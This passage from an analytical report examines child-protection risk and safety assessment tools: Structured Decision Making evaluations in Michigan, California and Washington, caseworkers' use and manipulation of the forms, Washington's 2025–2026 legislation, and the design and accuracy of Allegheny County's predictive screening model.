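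The Children's Research Center tested the response trees with six months of California data. Workers removed children in 13 percent of the cases that the trees marked for an immediate response and in 3.2 percent of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it partly reflects the agency's own behavior. An investigator who rushes to a home because the case is marked urgent may expect danger and may arrive before a relative has had time to take the child in.

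At the first visit, the investigator completes a safety assessment. The sample form lists 11 specific threats, such as a violent caregiver, a family about to flee or a dangerous home, and has a space for any other. If a threat is present, the investigator must consider ways to protect the child at home, starting with the least restrictive, such as having a neighbor keep watch, and use placement only as a last resort. OJJDP cites an Illinois study in which injuries to children in the 60 days after an investigation became less common once the state began using a safety assessment. The study compared injuries over time without a control group, so another change in Illinois may explain the decline. OJJDP concedes that safety tools are hard to validate. Injuries soon after a visit are rare, and a child whom CPS removes because of a real danger cannot be injured at home.

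If the agency opens a case, workers use another form to rate the family's strengths and needs and identify its three most serious problems for the case plan. In a California field test, workers who rated the same families agreed at least 80 percent of the time on whether a need existed, for most of the needs on the form. Agreement on the exact point on a four-point scale was 85 percent for substance abuse but only 64 percent for parenting skills. Chance agreement inflates these raw percentages.

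SDM as a whole is therefore mostly consensus-based, and only the risk assessment at its center is actuarial.

### Michigan's pilot counties

A tool can sort families well and still make no difference to children if nobody acts on the results. Michigan introduced SDM in 13 counties in 1992 while the others carried on as before, so its effect on children could be tested. The Children's Research Center compared the pilot counties with 11 similar ones. It followed about 900 families from each group for 12 months, all with a report substantiated between September 1992 and October 1993.

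Caseworkers in the pilot counties closed more low- and moderate-risk cases right after substantiation, while those in the comparison counties closed more high- and intensive-risk ones. High-risk families in the pilot counties were more likely to get parenting classes, family counseling, mental health care and substance abuse treatment.

In the pilot counties, 6.2 percent of families had a new substantiated report within the year, compared with 13.2 percent in the comparison counties. Rates of new reports, removals to foster care and injuries were also lower in the pilot counties, but by smaller margins. OJJDP gives exact figures only for substantiations.

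Those percentages represent about 32 of 518 families in the pilot counties and 71 of 536 in the others. If the families were independent of one another, the margin of error would put the true difference between 3.5 and 10.5 percentage points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. But families in the same county share supervisors, judges and treatment programs. Because the state introduced SDM county by county, the study is closer to a comparison of 24 counties than of 1,054 families, and the real margin of error is wider.

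The state also did not choose the pilot counties at random. Researchers can match counties on size or poverty, but matching them on the quality of their managers is much harder. A county eager to try a new system may already be well run, and its families might have done better anyway. Comparing each county's results before and after 1992 would have helped rule this out.

Substantiations are also hard to interpret as an outcome, because the agencies that used SDM decided whether to substantiate new reports. If SDM training made workers in the pilot counties demand stronger evidence, substantiations would fall even if parents behaved no differently. The lower rate of new reports is better evidence, because most reports come from people outside the agency. Closer contact with high-risk families could have increased reports in the pilot counties, since those families saw more professionals who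 might report them, so the lower rate there is stronger evidence in SDM's favor.

OJJDP also argues that SDM helped workers decide which cases to close, because families whose cases were closed in the pilot counties had fewer new reports than families whose cases were closed elsewhere. But if workers close more low-risk cases and fewer high-risk ones, families with closed cases will have fewer new reports even if SDM protects nobody. Only the results for all families, with open and closed cases combined, can show a benefit.

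Even if the benefit was real, the risk score may not have produced it. The pilot counties also received the needs assessment, new rules for case plans, regular reassessments and the monthly contact standards. An agency that gave its workers the score alone might see no improvement. Even an accurate assessment did not ensure that Michigan families received services. Among families with a serious or chronic substance abuse problem, 51.8 percent received no services for it. Some refused, but for 37.4 percent nobody had made a referral.

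The evaluation is encouraging but far from decisive, and the organization that conducted it had designed the system. OJJDP acknowledges that no other agency had repeated a study of the same rigor. OJJDP's supporting evidence came from the Wisconsin counties, where the agencies had also chosen which families to serve.

### Outcome rates by risk level and race

In California, the Children's Research Center followed 2,511 families for two years. The tool placed 352 at low risk, 1,067 at moderate, 819 at high and 273 at very high. Fewer than 8 percent of the low-risk families had a new substantiated report, compared with 44 percent of the very-high-risk families.

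This gap is much wider than the one WARM showed in Baird and Wagner's study, though the two comparisons differ in length, place and number of risk levels. The California figures also compare only the lowest and highest risk groups. The very-high-risk group contained just 11 percent of the families, and three-quarters were in the two middle groups, where the tool distinguishes less sharply. OJJDP does not say whether the developers had used these same families to build the form. If they had, the tool would probably do somewhat worse with new ones.

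Even at the very high risk level, 56 percent of families had no new substantiated report within two years. The developers therefore warn against removing children on the basis of a risk score, since placing every very-high-risk child in foster care would separate many families that would not have had another substantiated incident.

Critics also worried that items linked to poverty would make the tool biased against minority families. The developers compared the risk levels of 11,947 white and African American families in Michigan:

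| Families | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.5% | 30.7% | 45.1% | 13.7% |
| African American | 11.3% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 12.7% |

The top two risk levels contained 58.8 percent of the white families and 58.7 percent of the African American families. According to OJJDP, rates of later maltreatment within each risk level were also similar across racial groups. This result is more informative because it means that families at the same level were about equally likely to have a new finding of maltreatment, whatever their race. In California, an analysis for the state's social services department found no bias in any item or in the tool as a whole.

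These results are evidence against the claim that the form itself adds a racial disparity, but they don't address disparities that arise earlier. If people are quicker to report an African American family than a white family in similar circumstances, more African American families will be assessed. Those families will also have more earlier reports, which add points to their scores, and more later reports, which then seem to confirm the scores. A tool can therefore pass both of the developers' tests even when the outcome it predicts is skewed by differences in reporting.

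OJJDP also defends the risk tool by arguing that it cannot be responsible for the large number of African American children in foster care, because SDM bases removal on the safety assessment. The developers intended agencies to use the tools this way, but some states have not done so.

### What caseworkers do with the form

For a dissertation, Bosk interviewed 35 CPS workers in an unnamed state and asked them to go through their recent cases and show how they had completed the forms. The workers were volunteers, and 15 had been in their jobs for less than two years, so their views may not be typical. But they describe things that a validation study, which compares scores with outcomes, would miss.

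The state had attached heavy consequences to the score. If an investigator substantiated a report and the family scored high, the parent automatically went on a central registry. People on the registry could not hold jobs that brought them into contact with children, accompany their own children on field trips or take in a relative's child. An intensive score called for a petition to remove the children. Workers could override the score upward but not downward. One worker, describing a mother whose child had been exposed to domestic violence, told Bosk, "We don't make the decision, the computer does."

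Many of the workers' complaints were about families getting points for things a parent had not done or could no longer change. A family with several children, one of them very young, and a few old reports could score close to the high risk level before the investigator considered the current allegation. In one case, a mother of three was living with a violent partner in a house with a broken water main. She accepted counseling, worked with a family preservation program and wanted help finding her own home, but her score was still so high that the worker had to take her to court. The worker agreed that she needed help but thought that whether she was considered a danger should depend on her own decisions, not on what had happened to her.

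A statistician could reply that the points aren't a judgment of the mother, and that if families with her history do have more new reports, leaving the history out would make the tool less accurate. That is a good answer when the result is an offer of help or more frequent visits, but a much weaker one when the result is a registry listing that makes her lose a job, because such a penalty normally requires proof of what a person did.

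Earlier reports pose a particular problem because the state's form counted them whether or not CPS had substantiated them, and workers described neighbors and former partners who called repeatedly out of spite. The investigators estimated that 50 to 80 percent of their caseload consisted of plainly false reports with personal motives, and that nearly half of those families scored high. These are impressions rather than counts, but the mechanism is plausible. A validation study that used new reports as the outcome would not reveal it. A hostile neighbor who has called four times will probably call a fifth, so the study would treat the family's high score as accurate even if the child was not in danger.

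The form had one domestic violence item on the neglect scale and another on the abuse scale, and the state used only the higher of the two totals. One worker complained that the form counted domestic violence twice, and Bosk agrees that this raises a family's score. The complaint rests on a misunderstanding, because points from the two items were never added together. Having the item on both scales has the smaller effect of giving a family two chances to cross a cutoff.

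Some workers filled in the form to get the result they wanted. One described going back over the answers, deciding that a problem was not so big after all, and so changing the family's category. Another said the form was numerical but "clearly you can manipulate it." Workers also used discretion without setting out to. In one case, a mother had tested positive for drugs and later tested negative, and the form asked only whether she had a substance abuse problem. Her worker answered no, but was uneasy about what a supervisor would say. Either answer was defensible, and the choice affected the score. The state had a manual with definitions for such cases, but some workers never consulted it.

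Bosk cites a 2000 study by Lyle and Graham, which found that workers in Illinois inflated risk scores to get services for their clients. Baird's reliability test could not detect this kind of adjustment because its readers were not helping a family and did not know the point values.

Such adjustments could also mislead managers. OJJDP shows how an agency can use SDM data to track its caseload, with an example in which the share of substantiated families at high or very high risk grew between 1993 and 1998. It treats the growth as clear evidence that the families had changed, but the growth could also mean that workers had learned which answers would get a family into a program.

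Because workers cannot lower a score, they have a further incentive not to substantiate a report when they think the consequences would be unfair. One investigator visited a family whose history put its score "through the roof" but found plenty of food and clothing and no sign of neglect. The investigator did not substantiate the report, so the score had no effect. If there had been some minor neglect, substantiating it would have put a parent on the registry. If workers decide against substantiating reports for this reason, researchers who later use substantiated reports to recheck the tool will be using findings that the tool helped to shape.

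### The formula and the worker's judgment

In 2001, well before Bosk's interviews, the developers wrote that SDM does not replace caseworkers' judgment but gives it a framework, and that overrides allow for whatever a form leaves out. In a 2008 document that Bosk quotes, the Children's Research Center repeated that staff "still need to exercise professional judgment." On this account, a state misuses the tool if it forbids workers to lower a score, lists parents on a registry because of their score, and files for removal when the score reaches the top level.

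This defense is largely right about the registry and removals, since the developers had warned against basing placement on risk. But California also restricts overrides, so that rule is not peculiar to one state. The restriction is understandable, because when a child dies after a worker has lowered a score, the mistake is public and someone may lose a job, while few people outside a family hear about months of unnecessary supervision. Bosk (2016), in *What Counts?*, concludes that the rules probably lead the state to overestimate risk.

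*The Goldilocks Problem* (2020), which compares how two states set policy for the SDM risk assessment, places less of the blame on individual workers. It attributes the differences in use to a conflict within the tool, which combines a formula with professional judgment but offers very little guidance on what to do when they disagree. Each state fills the gap with its own policy. If this is right, a validation study from one state is weak evidence of how the same form will affect families in another, even if the form ranks families equally well in both.

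Workers may ignore many scores when policy allows it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in a system that used computer-generated scores instead of SDM forms. The workers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. That may be sensible, because a middling score adds little to what a worker already knows. As a result, a tool can influence decisions less than its accuracy across the whole range suggests.

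Bosk proposes that workers should be able to lower a risk level as well as raise it, with a committee of experts reviewing each request. The usual objection is that the tool was meant to improve on workers' judgment, and the tests of WARM lend this objection some support. An agency could test the proposal with its own records by logging every request to lower a score, leaving the scores unchanged for a trial period, and then checking whether those families had fewer new reports than others with the same number of points.

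## What Washington used after WARM

On October 27, 2007, CPS offices across Washington replaced WARM's matrix with the SDM risk assessment. They used California's form, which researchers had built from that state's cases, to rate each family's risk as low, moderate, moderately high or high. SDM included six tools by then, but Washington adopted only this one, so it had no SDM tool for screening reports, assessing safety or planning services.

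The Washington State Institute for Public Policy attributes the decision partly to two studies in which WARM had predicted poorly, the 1999 study by English and colleagues and Baird and Wagner's comparison. In the 1999 data, high-risk families had fewer new reports than moderate-risk ones, but that reversal may have been temporary. Marshall, one of the study's co-authors, told the institute in 2011 about a newer departmental study of both tools. With either tool, families at higher risk levels were more likely to have a new report than those at lower levels. Baird and Wagner's comparison was therefore the better reason for the change.

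### An index of disproportionality

The year the state switched to SDM, the legislature also created a committee to study whether minority children were overrepresented in the child welfare system. They were, and in 2009 the legislature asked the institute whether SDM had reduced the problem. There was some reason to expect it had, since a form that adds up points leaves less room for a caseworker's overall impression of a family.

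The institute used two measures. The first compares how often children of different races are the subject of a report. In the first half of 2008, CPS had reports about 2,624 American Indian children, out of an estimated 63,202 in the state:

2,624 / 63,202 × 1,000 = 42 per 1,000

The rate was 42 per 1,000 for American Indian children and 16 per 1,000 for white children. The index for American Indian children was therefore 2.6, meaning they were 2.6 times as likely as white children to be the subject of a report.

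The second measure covers only children who already have a report. In 2007, 11.8 percent of these American Indian children entered out-of-home care, compared with 8.0 percent of the white children, for an index of about 1.5. Multiplying the two indexes suggests that an American Indian child was roughly 3.9 times as likely as a white child to be reported and then removed. Only the second index could show the risk tool's effect on removals, because caseworkers filled in the form after a report had arrived.

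### Removals and new reports after the switch

Every office changed tools on the same day, so the institute could not compare offices using SDM with offices still using WARM. Instead, it compared children who had accepted reports in the first six months of 2008 with children who had them in the same months of 2004 through 2007, almost 90,000 in all. It adjusted for the children's ages, the alleged maltreatment, the family's earlier reports, the type of reporter, the region and several other factors. It then assumed that any remaining difference in 2008 came from SDM.

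To compare new reports, the institute followed children from the first three months of 2007 and 2008 for six months. It left out new reports made within a week, because they might concern the same incident, and most children whom CPS had removed within two weeks.

These are the odds ratios for the period after the switch, where 1 means no change:

| Children | Removal from home | New accepted report |
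|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| American Indian | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Black | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Asian | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Latino | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Only the increase in removals of Black children was statistically significant. CPS removed 13.5 percent of Black children with accepted reports before SDM and, after adjustment, 16.7 percent in 2008. With about 2,000 such children in each six-month period, the difference is roughly 60 more removals. The institute's summary also lists an increase in new reports about Black children, but its detailed results show that chance could explain it.

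The institute did not attribute the additional removals to SDM, because removal figures for Black children had already been changing sharply from year to year. In 2005, for example, Black children with reports were no more likely to be removed than white children with reports. Part of this variation followed the rate of reporting. In years when Black children had more reports relative to white children, CPS removed a smaller share of the Black children reported. The institute could not explain the rest of the variation.

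This is a good reason for caution, even though the probability of getting such a large difference by chance was only 0.0003. That calculation ignores changes, such as a new policy or court practice, that can affect thousands of children at once. The study included only one year with SDM, so one unusual year could produce the same result.

The timing of removals is another reason to doubt that the tool caused the increase. Heaton, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment Redesign Final Report*, examined children who entered out-of-home care after an accepted report in 2023. Half entered care within three days of the report and 80 percent within 19 days. State policy later gave caseworkers up to 60 days to complete the SDM form. If the timing was similar in 2008, most of the children removed that year had entered care before caseworkers had to calculate a risk score. Caseworkers also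 had a separate safety assessment for deciding whether a child could stay at home. The institute was therefore not surprised that SDM had no overall effect on removals.

The result for new reports is more disappointing. A better ranking of families should help if CPS uses it to give services to those most likely to have another report. But the institute did not examine whether caseworkers changed who got services, and the families in its 2008 sample entered the system only a few months after the switch. Still, its analysis included more than 16,000 children, enough to detect an improvement as large as the gap in new substantiated reports between Michigan's pilot and comparison counties. The pilot counties had also adopted other SDM tools, and Washington's experience suggests that the risk form achieves little by itself.

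### The SDM intake tool

Washington added an SDM intake tool sometime between May 2011, when the institute listed the risk assessment as the state's only SDM tool, and June 2017, the date on a manual for the intake tool. The state probably added it for family assessment response, Washington's version of alternative response. The Washington State Legislature required the department to develop an intake screening tool before introducing family assessment response.

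*Structured Decision Making for Intake* is the manual from the Department of Children, Youth, and Families (DCYF), which took over CPS in 2018. The intake worker goes through up to three steps, and a supervisor reviews the result.

1. **Sufficiency.** The report must meet three conditions. The alleged victim is under 18. The alleged abuser is a parent, a guardian, someone acting as a parent, a caregiver in a licensed or regulated facility, or unknown. The allegation, if true, would at least minimally meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect.
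2. **Risk only.** If the report fails the first step, the worker checks a list of dangerous situations. These include a registered sex offender who may have unsupervised contact with a child, a history of serious injury from abuse, and a newborn whose parent's drug use creates an imminent risk of serious harm. The list also has a space for "other." One match is enough for CPS to respond, usually within 24 hours. If nothing matches, the worker screens the report out, unless it concerns a licensed facility, in which case the department treats it as a licensing matter.
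3. **Response.** For a report that passed the first step, the worker answers the questions in a decision tree for physical abuse, neglect or sexual abuse. The result is an investigation starting within 24 hours, an investigation starting within 72 hours, or a family assessment starting within 72 hours. The tree for sexual abuse always leads to an investigation.

A child's age strongly affects the trees' results. Any accepted allegation of physical abuse of a child under four leads to a visit within 24 hours, as does any injury to a baby who cannot yet move around. Under this rule, each call from Eli Creekmore's day care about his bruises would have required a visit within a day.

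Some results depend on the manual's definitions. In the earlier example, a teacher reports that a six-year-old boy and his baby sister were alone overnight on Saturday. The report passes the first step as an allegation of neglect by a parent. The neglect tree then has a box for a child under six who is "unsupervised/alone," which requires a visit within 24 hours. The baby is under six, but the manual's definition also requires the child to be alone, or with an incapacitated caregiver, at the time of the report. If the teacher calls on Monday and the mother is home and sober, the box does not apply. With only one earlier report and none of the other listed dangers, the family would get a family assessment within 72 hours. A worker who read the box but not the definition would send an investigator instead.

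The worker can also apply an override. The response must be faster if, for example, the family may flee or a child in the household has already died from abuse. It can be slower if the child is somewhere safe for at least 72 hours. Only a supervisor can change the response for any other reason, by one level in either direction and with a written explanation. This is more flexible than California's rule for the risk assessment, which allows discretionary changes only upward.

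The new tool has much in common with WARM's intake rule:

| | WARM in the mid-1990s | SDM intake tool |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the child | Required | Not a separate condition |
| Unknown abuser | Not listed as sufficient | Sufficient |
| Danger without a qualifying allegation | Worker judges whether harm is imminent | Worker checks a list, with space for other dangers |
| Urgency and type of response | Worker chooses a risk tag from 0 to 5 | Worker follows a decision tree |
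| Minimum response to an accepted report | None for a tag of 0; phone inquiries could suffice for 1 or 2 | Contact with the child within 72 hours |

Both start with a legal test rather than a prediction, and neither adds up points. The largest change is in the minimum response. CPS can no longer accept a report and then close it after a few phone calls, so the decision to accept a report matters more.

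That decision also depends on the law. If the state narrows its definition of neglect, fewer reports pass the first step even if the form stays the same. DCYF's *Current Memos*, a list of policy updates, includes a change to the definition of abuse and neglect that took effect on July 1, 2025, so comparing screening rates before and after that date would not isolate the effect of the tool.

### The safety assessment and its proposed replacement

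Washington's safety assessment is the department's own tool rather than part of SDM. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*, a summary of state policy, caseworkers must complete it within 30 days of a report and again at certain later points. They check for specific threats and use a set of criteria to decide whether each is serious enough to make the child unsafe. If one is, they decide whether a safety plan can control it at home. For example, a grandmother might move in to supervise a toddler whose father has been using drugs. If no plan would work, the department takes steps to remove the child.

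This assessment is a more likely source of disparities in removals than the risk form that the institute had studied. The department studied it in DCYF's *Examination of the Racial Disparities Present in Child Welfare Assessment of Safety* (2022), as part of an effort to stop using biased assessments. The department considered evaluating its own tools a key step because it reasoned that assessments guide the main decisions in a case, including removal and referral to services, so bias in an assessment can affect everything that follows.

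The department was by then working on a larger redesign with Chapin Hall, a policy research center. The project ran from 2021 to 2024 and aimed to create a single assessment system that would reduce disproportionality affecting children of color, Native American children, children with disabilities and children from low-income families. Heaton and colleagues reviewed five safety assessments and eight tools for assessing strengths and needs, including SDM in both groups. A department team then scored the strengths-and-needs tools on 16 criteria and chose the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale (NCFAS), on which caseworkers rate aspects of family life from "clear strength" to "clear challenge."

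Caseworkers tested three forms:

- The *CPS Assessment*, for new cases, combined some NCFAS items with a slightly modified version of the existing safety assessment, which had 17 yes-or-no questions about threats.
- The *full NCFAS*, for cases that stayed open, had between 75 and 130 questions, followed by a tool for planning the case with the family.
- The *Brief Support Inventory* had 11 to 13 questions for parents about practical and financial needs.

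If a caseworker rated some part of family life as a moderate or serious challenge, the software showed a reminder beside the related safety threat. The caseworker still decided whether the threat was present.

In the first round, from January to March 2024, caseworkers said they were at least somewhat satisfied in 77 percent of responses, and rated the new forms at least somewhat better than the existing ones in 92 percent. They thought the questions led to deeper conversations. But typing up a full NCFAS most often took more than two hours, on top of the time spent with the family. Some caseworkers also thought that questions about religious practice and community safety reflected white middle-class standards. Chapin Hall recommended removing such questions, which could have added bias to a system meant to reduce it.

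The second round, from July to November, is harder to interpret. So few caseworkers completed the online forms that the researchers switched to focus groups. Caseworkers also said they had tried the full NCFAS only with families they already got along with and expected to talk willingly. Good conversations with those families are weak evidence of how the form would work with a parent who is angry at CPS.

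In separate focus groups, parents who had been through the system described caseworkers as judgmental and the process as unclear, and asked for a copy of the completed assessment. A copy would let parents see and dispute their ratings, which WARM's cooperation item had not allowed for.

Neither round tested whether two caseworkers would give the same family similar ratings, whether the ratings predicted harm, or whether disproportionality fell. The CPS Assessment was supposed to help caseworkers decide whether to close a case, refer the family to community help, provide services at home or remove a child, but the project had not set criteria for choosing among these options. WARM had a similar weakness, since it had many ratings but no clear rule for turning them into a decision. Heaton and colleagues recommended a further pilot in one office.

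### Two bills that would have required more testing

House Bill 1544, introduced in January 2025, would have required the department to study how to improve its assessment tool. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1544* (2025) listed aims that included better identifying the danger from fentanyl and other strong opioids and reducing cultural bias. It would also have required an outside researcher or the department's own research office to certify the risk assessment process at least every three years against current academic standards for validation.

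The certification requirement would have filled a gap left in 1987, when the legislature dropped its plan to require proof that WARM worked before it was used statewide. The law still requires a risk assessment process in investigations, but the wording that the bill would have amended doesn't require anyone to show that the process is accurate. Letting the department certify its own process was a weakness, though even an internal study could have shown whether a form built on data from California families worked in Washington.

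Nobody opposed the bill at the committee hearing. The supporting testimony included a complaint that the state was not assessing domestic violence, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1544* (2025). The complaint was too broad, since the intake tool already calls for a faster response if violence at home may leave the other parent unable to protect the child. A 2026 version of the bill added domestic violence to the proposed study and moved the deadline for reporting to the legislature to November 1, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB1544*. *WA HB1544* also lists 13 amendments proposed by three House members.

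The bill never reached a floor vote. PRIA's *Improving the risk assessment process used when investigating alleged child abuse*, a bill tracker, shows that it reached the House floor calendar on February 10, 2026, and went back to the Rules Committee on February 19. The same day it went into the "X" file, for bills the committee does not expect to advance. It was still there on March 5, a week before the session ended, according to Partners for Our Children's *Weekly Bill Tracker* (2026).

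A second bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6007* (2026), would have had the state institute study how screening tools used at intake affect services, removals, new reports and deaths. Court filings to place children under state protection had fallen every year since 2016, while critical incidents had risen. Critical incidents include deaths and near-deaths among children whose families have had contact with the system, according to Washington Senate Republicans' *Senate unanimously advances Warnick bill to evaluate DCYF child welfare assessment practices*.

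The two trends alone don't show that the screening tool is missing dangerous cases. The spread of fentanyl could have increased deaths, and the Keeping Families Together Act raised the legal standard for removing children. In July 2023, the department changed its safety assessment policy to match the act, according to Green's (2023) notice to staff, *Changes to 1120. Safety Assessment policy*. A study that followed screened-out families could have helped separate these explanations. The bill authorizing the Washington State Institute for Public Policy to evaluate outcomes passed the Senate 48 to 0, but the House did not vote on it, and it went back to the Senate when the session ended (PRIA, *Authorizing the Washington state institute for public policy to evaluate outcomes*).

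### The tools in force at the end of 2026

The redesign has not replaced the older tools. DCYF's *Thriving Families Initiative* still describes a comprehensive assessment system as something to develop, and the department's list of current memos, which runs to November 2026, includes no announcement of a new child welfare risk tool.

| Decision | Tool | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to respond to a report, and how quickly | SDM intake tool | Legal checklist, list of dangers and decision trees |
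| Whether a child is safe at home | The department's safety assessment | Questions about specific threats, followed by a safety plan if needed |
| Whether to offer services | SDM risk assessment | Points added up to one of four risk levels |

The last row is the least certain because DCYF's *2541. Risk Assessment* (2026), in effect since March 20, requires a risk assessment for accepted reports "to confirm the need for services" but does not specify SDM. The 2025 House report describes the department as using SDM's risk assessment, and it most likely still does, since there is no sign of a replacement. The new wording would let the department change tools without rewriting the policy.

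The earlier policy was much more specific about what the score meant for a family. The department had to offer services to families with a high score and could offer them to families with a moderately high score. A high score also sent the case to a child protection team if the child was six or younger. The department ended that requirement in February 2026 (Green, 2026, *Changes to 1740. Child Protection Teams (CPT) Policy and Procedures*). Caseworkers now hold a meeting with the family. If that is not possible, they must consult outside experts, regardless of the SDM score, when a child of six or younger is at risk of serious or imminent harm, or when professionals seriously disagree about removal.

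## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Washington's intake workers use a legal checklist to decide whether CPS should respond to a report. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, a worker making this decision also gets a number that a computer calculates from government records about the family. The county introduced this system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes it as the first automated predictive risk model to inform CPS decisions.

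Before then, the county's screeners had no risk tool. The county expected them to look up a family's records, but they had little guidance on how to use the information and relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels come from the tool itself, so the decisions were mistakes only if the tool rated the reports correctly.

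The county asked for proposals in 2014 and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein later wrote the main study of its racial effects with one other person.

### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, such as physical or sexual abuse. The county can investigate or dismiss other reports, called general protective services (GPS) reports, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The score is used only in decisions about GPS reports, which made up 79 percent of all reports in 2017, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019).

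Suppose the teacher in the earlier example works in Pittsburgh and calls about the six-year-old boy and his baby sister whose mother left them alone overnight. The allegation is neglect, so it is a GPS report. The screener takes down the details, identifies the people in the household and matches their names to the county's Data Warehouse. In 2017 the warehouse held more than 640 million records from 29 kinds of social service program (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). The screener then runs the tool, which calculates a score for each child from records about that child, any other children, the parents and the alleged abuser.

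The score estimates the likelihood that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years." That overstates what the score measures, since many children who come to harm stay at home.

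Scores run from 1 to 20, and each covers 5 percent of the children in the data used to build the model. A child who scores 20 is in the top 5 percent, but is not necessarily twice as likely to be removed from home as a child who scores 10.

The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If the boy scores 11 and his sister 14, the report gets a 14. Two rules then apply to very high and very low scores:

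| Result | Condition | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score is 18 to 20, and at least one child is 16 or younger | A notice without a number | Investigate |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score is 1 to 12, and every child is at least 7 | A notice without a number | Screen out |
| Neither | All other reports | The number | None |

The baby's age rules out the low-risk protocol, and a score of 14 is too low for the high-risk one. The screener therefore sees the score and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor has the final say. If the boy had recently been in foster care, his score might have been 18, and the computer would have selected an investigation by default.

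A supervisor can override either default, and must give written reasons for screening out a high-risk report. The county describes overrides as the supervisor's decision, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say a screener can send a low-risk report for investigation without a supervisor's approval.

The investigator never sees the score, so it has no direct consequences for a family after screening, unlike the SDM scores in the state that Bosk studied. It can still lead to a removal by causing an investigation that would not otherwise have happened.

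### Three versions of the model

The first version had two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether a child whose report the county screened out would be reported again. The screener saw the higher score. For the tool's first four months, the county displayed a score only if a child in the report already had a county record. Many newborns therefore had no score, even if their parents had long histories with the county, and the county soon relaxed the rule.

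*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why the second version dropped the model that predicted new reports. A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so the model gave Black children higher scores.

| Version | In use from | Outcome predicted | Main changes |
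|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 | Removal or a new report | – |
| 2 | November 2018 | Removal | Adds birth records and the current allegation; drops public benefits records and most details of mental health and drug treatment |
| 3 | July 2019 | Removal | Adds new data and recalculates the weights |

The high- and low-risk protocols in their present form began with version 2, although the county already investigated the highest-scoring reports by default under version 1. The low-risk protocol at first covered only families with a highest score of 10 or less and no children under 12. The county widened it in October 2019.

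Version 3 was the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in April 2024. The county was still using the tool at the end of October 2026. Its web page doesn't list a version, but there is no sign of a version 4, so version 3 is probably still in use, perhaps with smaller updates.

### What goes into the score

To build version 2, the developers started with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report. They trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 records from reports the county had investigated, because they could not know what would have happened if it had investigated the others. The tool also scores families like those whose reports were not investigated, and its accuracy for them is less certain.

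The developers started with 451 possible predictors. With so many, an ordinary regression gives weight to coincidences in the old data. They used a method called LASSO, which looks for the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₁|)

where the b's are the weights and λ sets the size of a penalty on them. A predictor has to reduce the error by enough to pay for its weight, or its weight becomes zero. LASSO kept 126 predictors. Two more complex machine-learning methods, random forest and XGBoost, were about equally accurate, but the developers chose LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to check for faults.

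The published list for version 2 includes:

- the number of recent reports, founded allegations, case openings and foster care placements
- the type of allegation in the current report
- the ages of the children, parents and alleged abusers
- months in the county jail or on juvenile probation
- facts from the child's birth record, such as the mother's education, whether she smoked and whether Medicaid paid for the delivery
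- the local poverty rate

The tool's items and data don't come from WARM. None of the listed predictors is a WARM-style caseworker rating of the parent's cooperation, parenting skills or recognition of the problem, and the developers used records from Pennsylvania rather than Washington.

Caseworkers' judgments still reach the model indirectly, through the findings of earlier investigations. The model doesn't use race, but poverty, jail and past CPS involvement are unevenly distributed between Black and white families.

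### How accurately it predicts removal

The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78. In a 2018 paper, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, who included two of the developers, explained that this was too high. When the developers split the records into training and test data, they had kept each child's records together but had sometimes separated siblings. Siblings share parents and often enter foster care together, so the model was partly tested on families in its training data.

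For version 2, the developers kept the children in a report together. The AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. *Better Together* (2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, cites an internal county report from 2019 that gave 0.72. These figures are all well above WARM's 0.54, but WARM's figure is for substantiated reports, and removal may be easier to predict, especially for a model that includes earlier removals.

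These are the results of the protocols as first designed for version 2, in reports that the developers had held back for testing:

| | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reports | 23.8% | 4.1% |
| Share of these reports followed by a child's removal within two years | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Share of all reports followed by removal that the protocol covered | 53.7% | 1.5% |

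These figures imply that a child's removal followed about 21 percent of all the test reports. The rate was more than twice as high for reports with a high-risk notice, but slightly over half of the notices were false alarms, and 46 percent of the reports followed by a removal had no notice. About 55 percent of children who scored 20, the highest score, entered foster care within two years.

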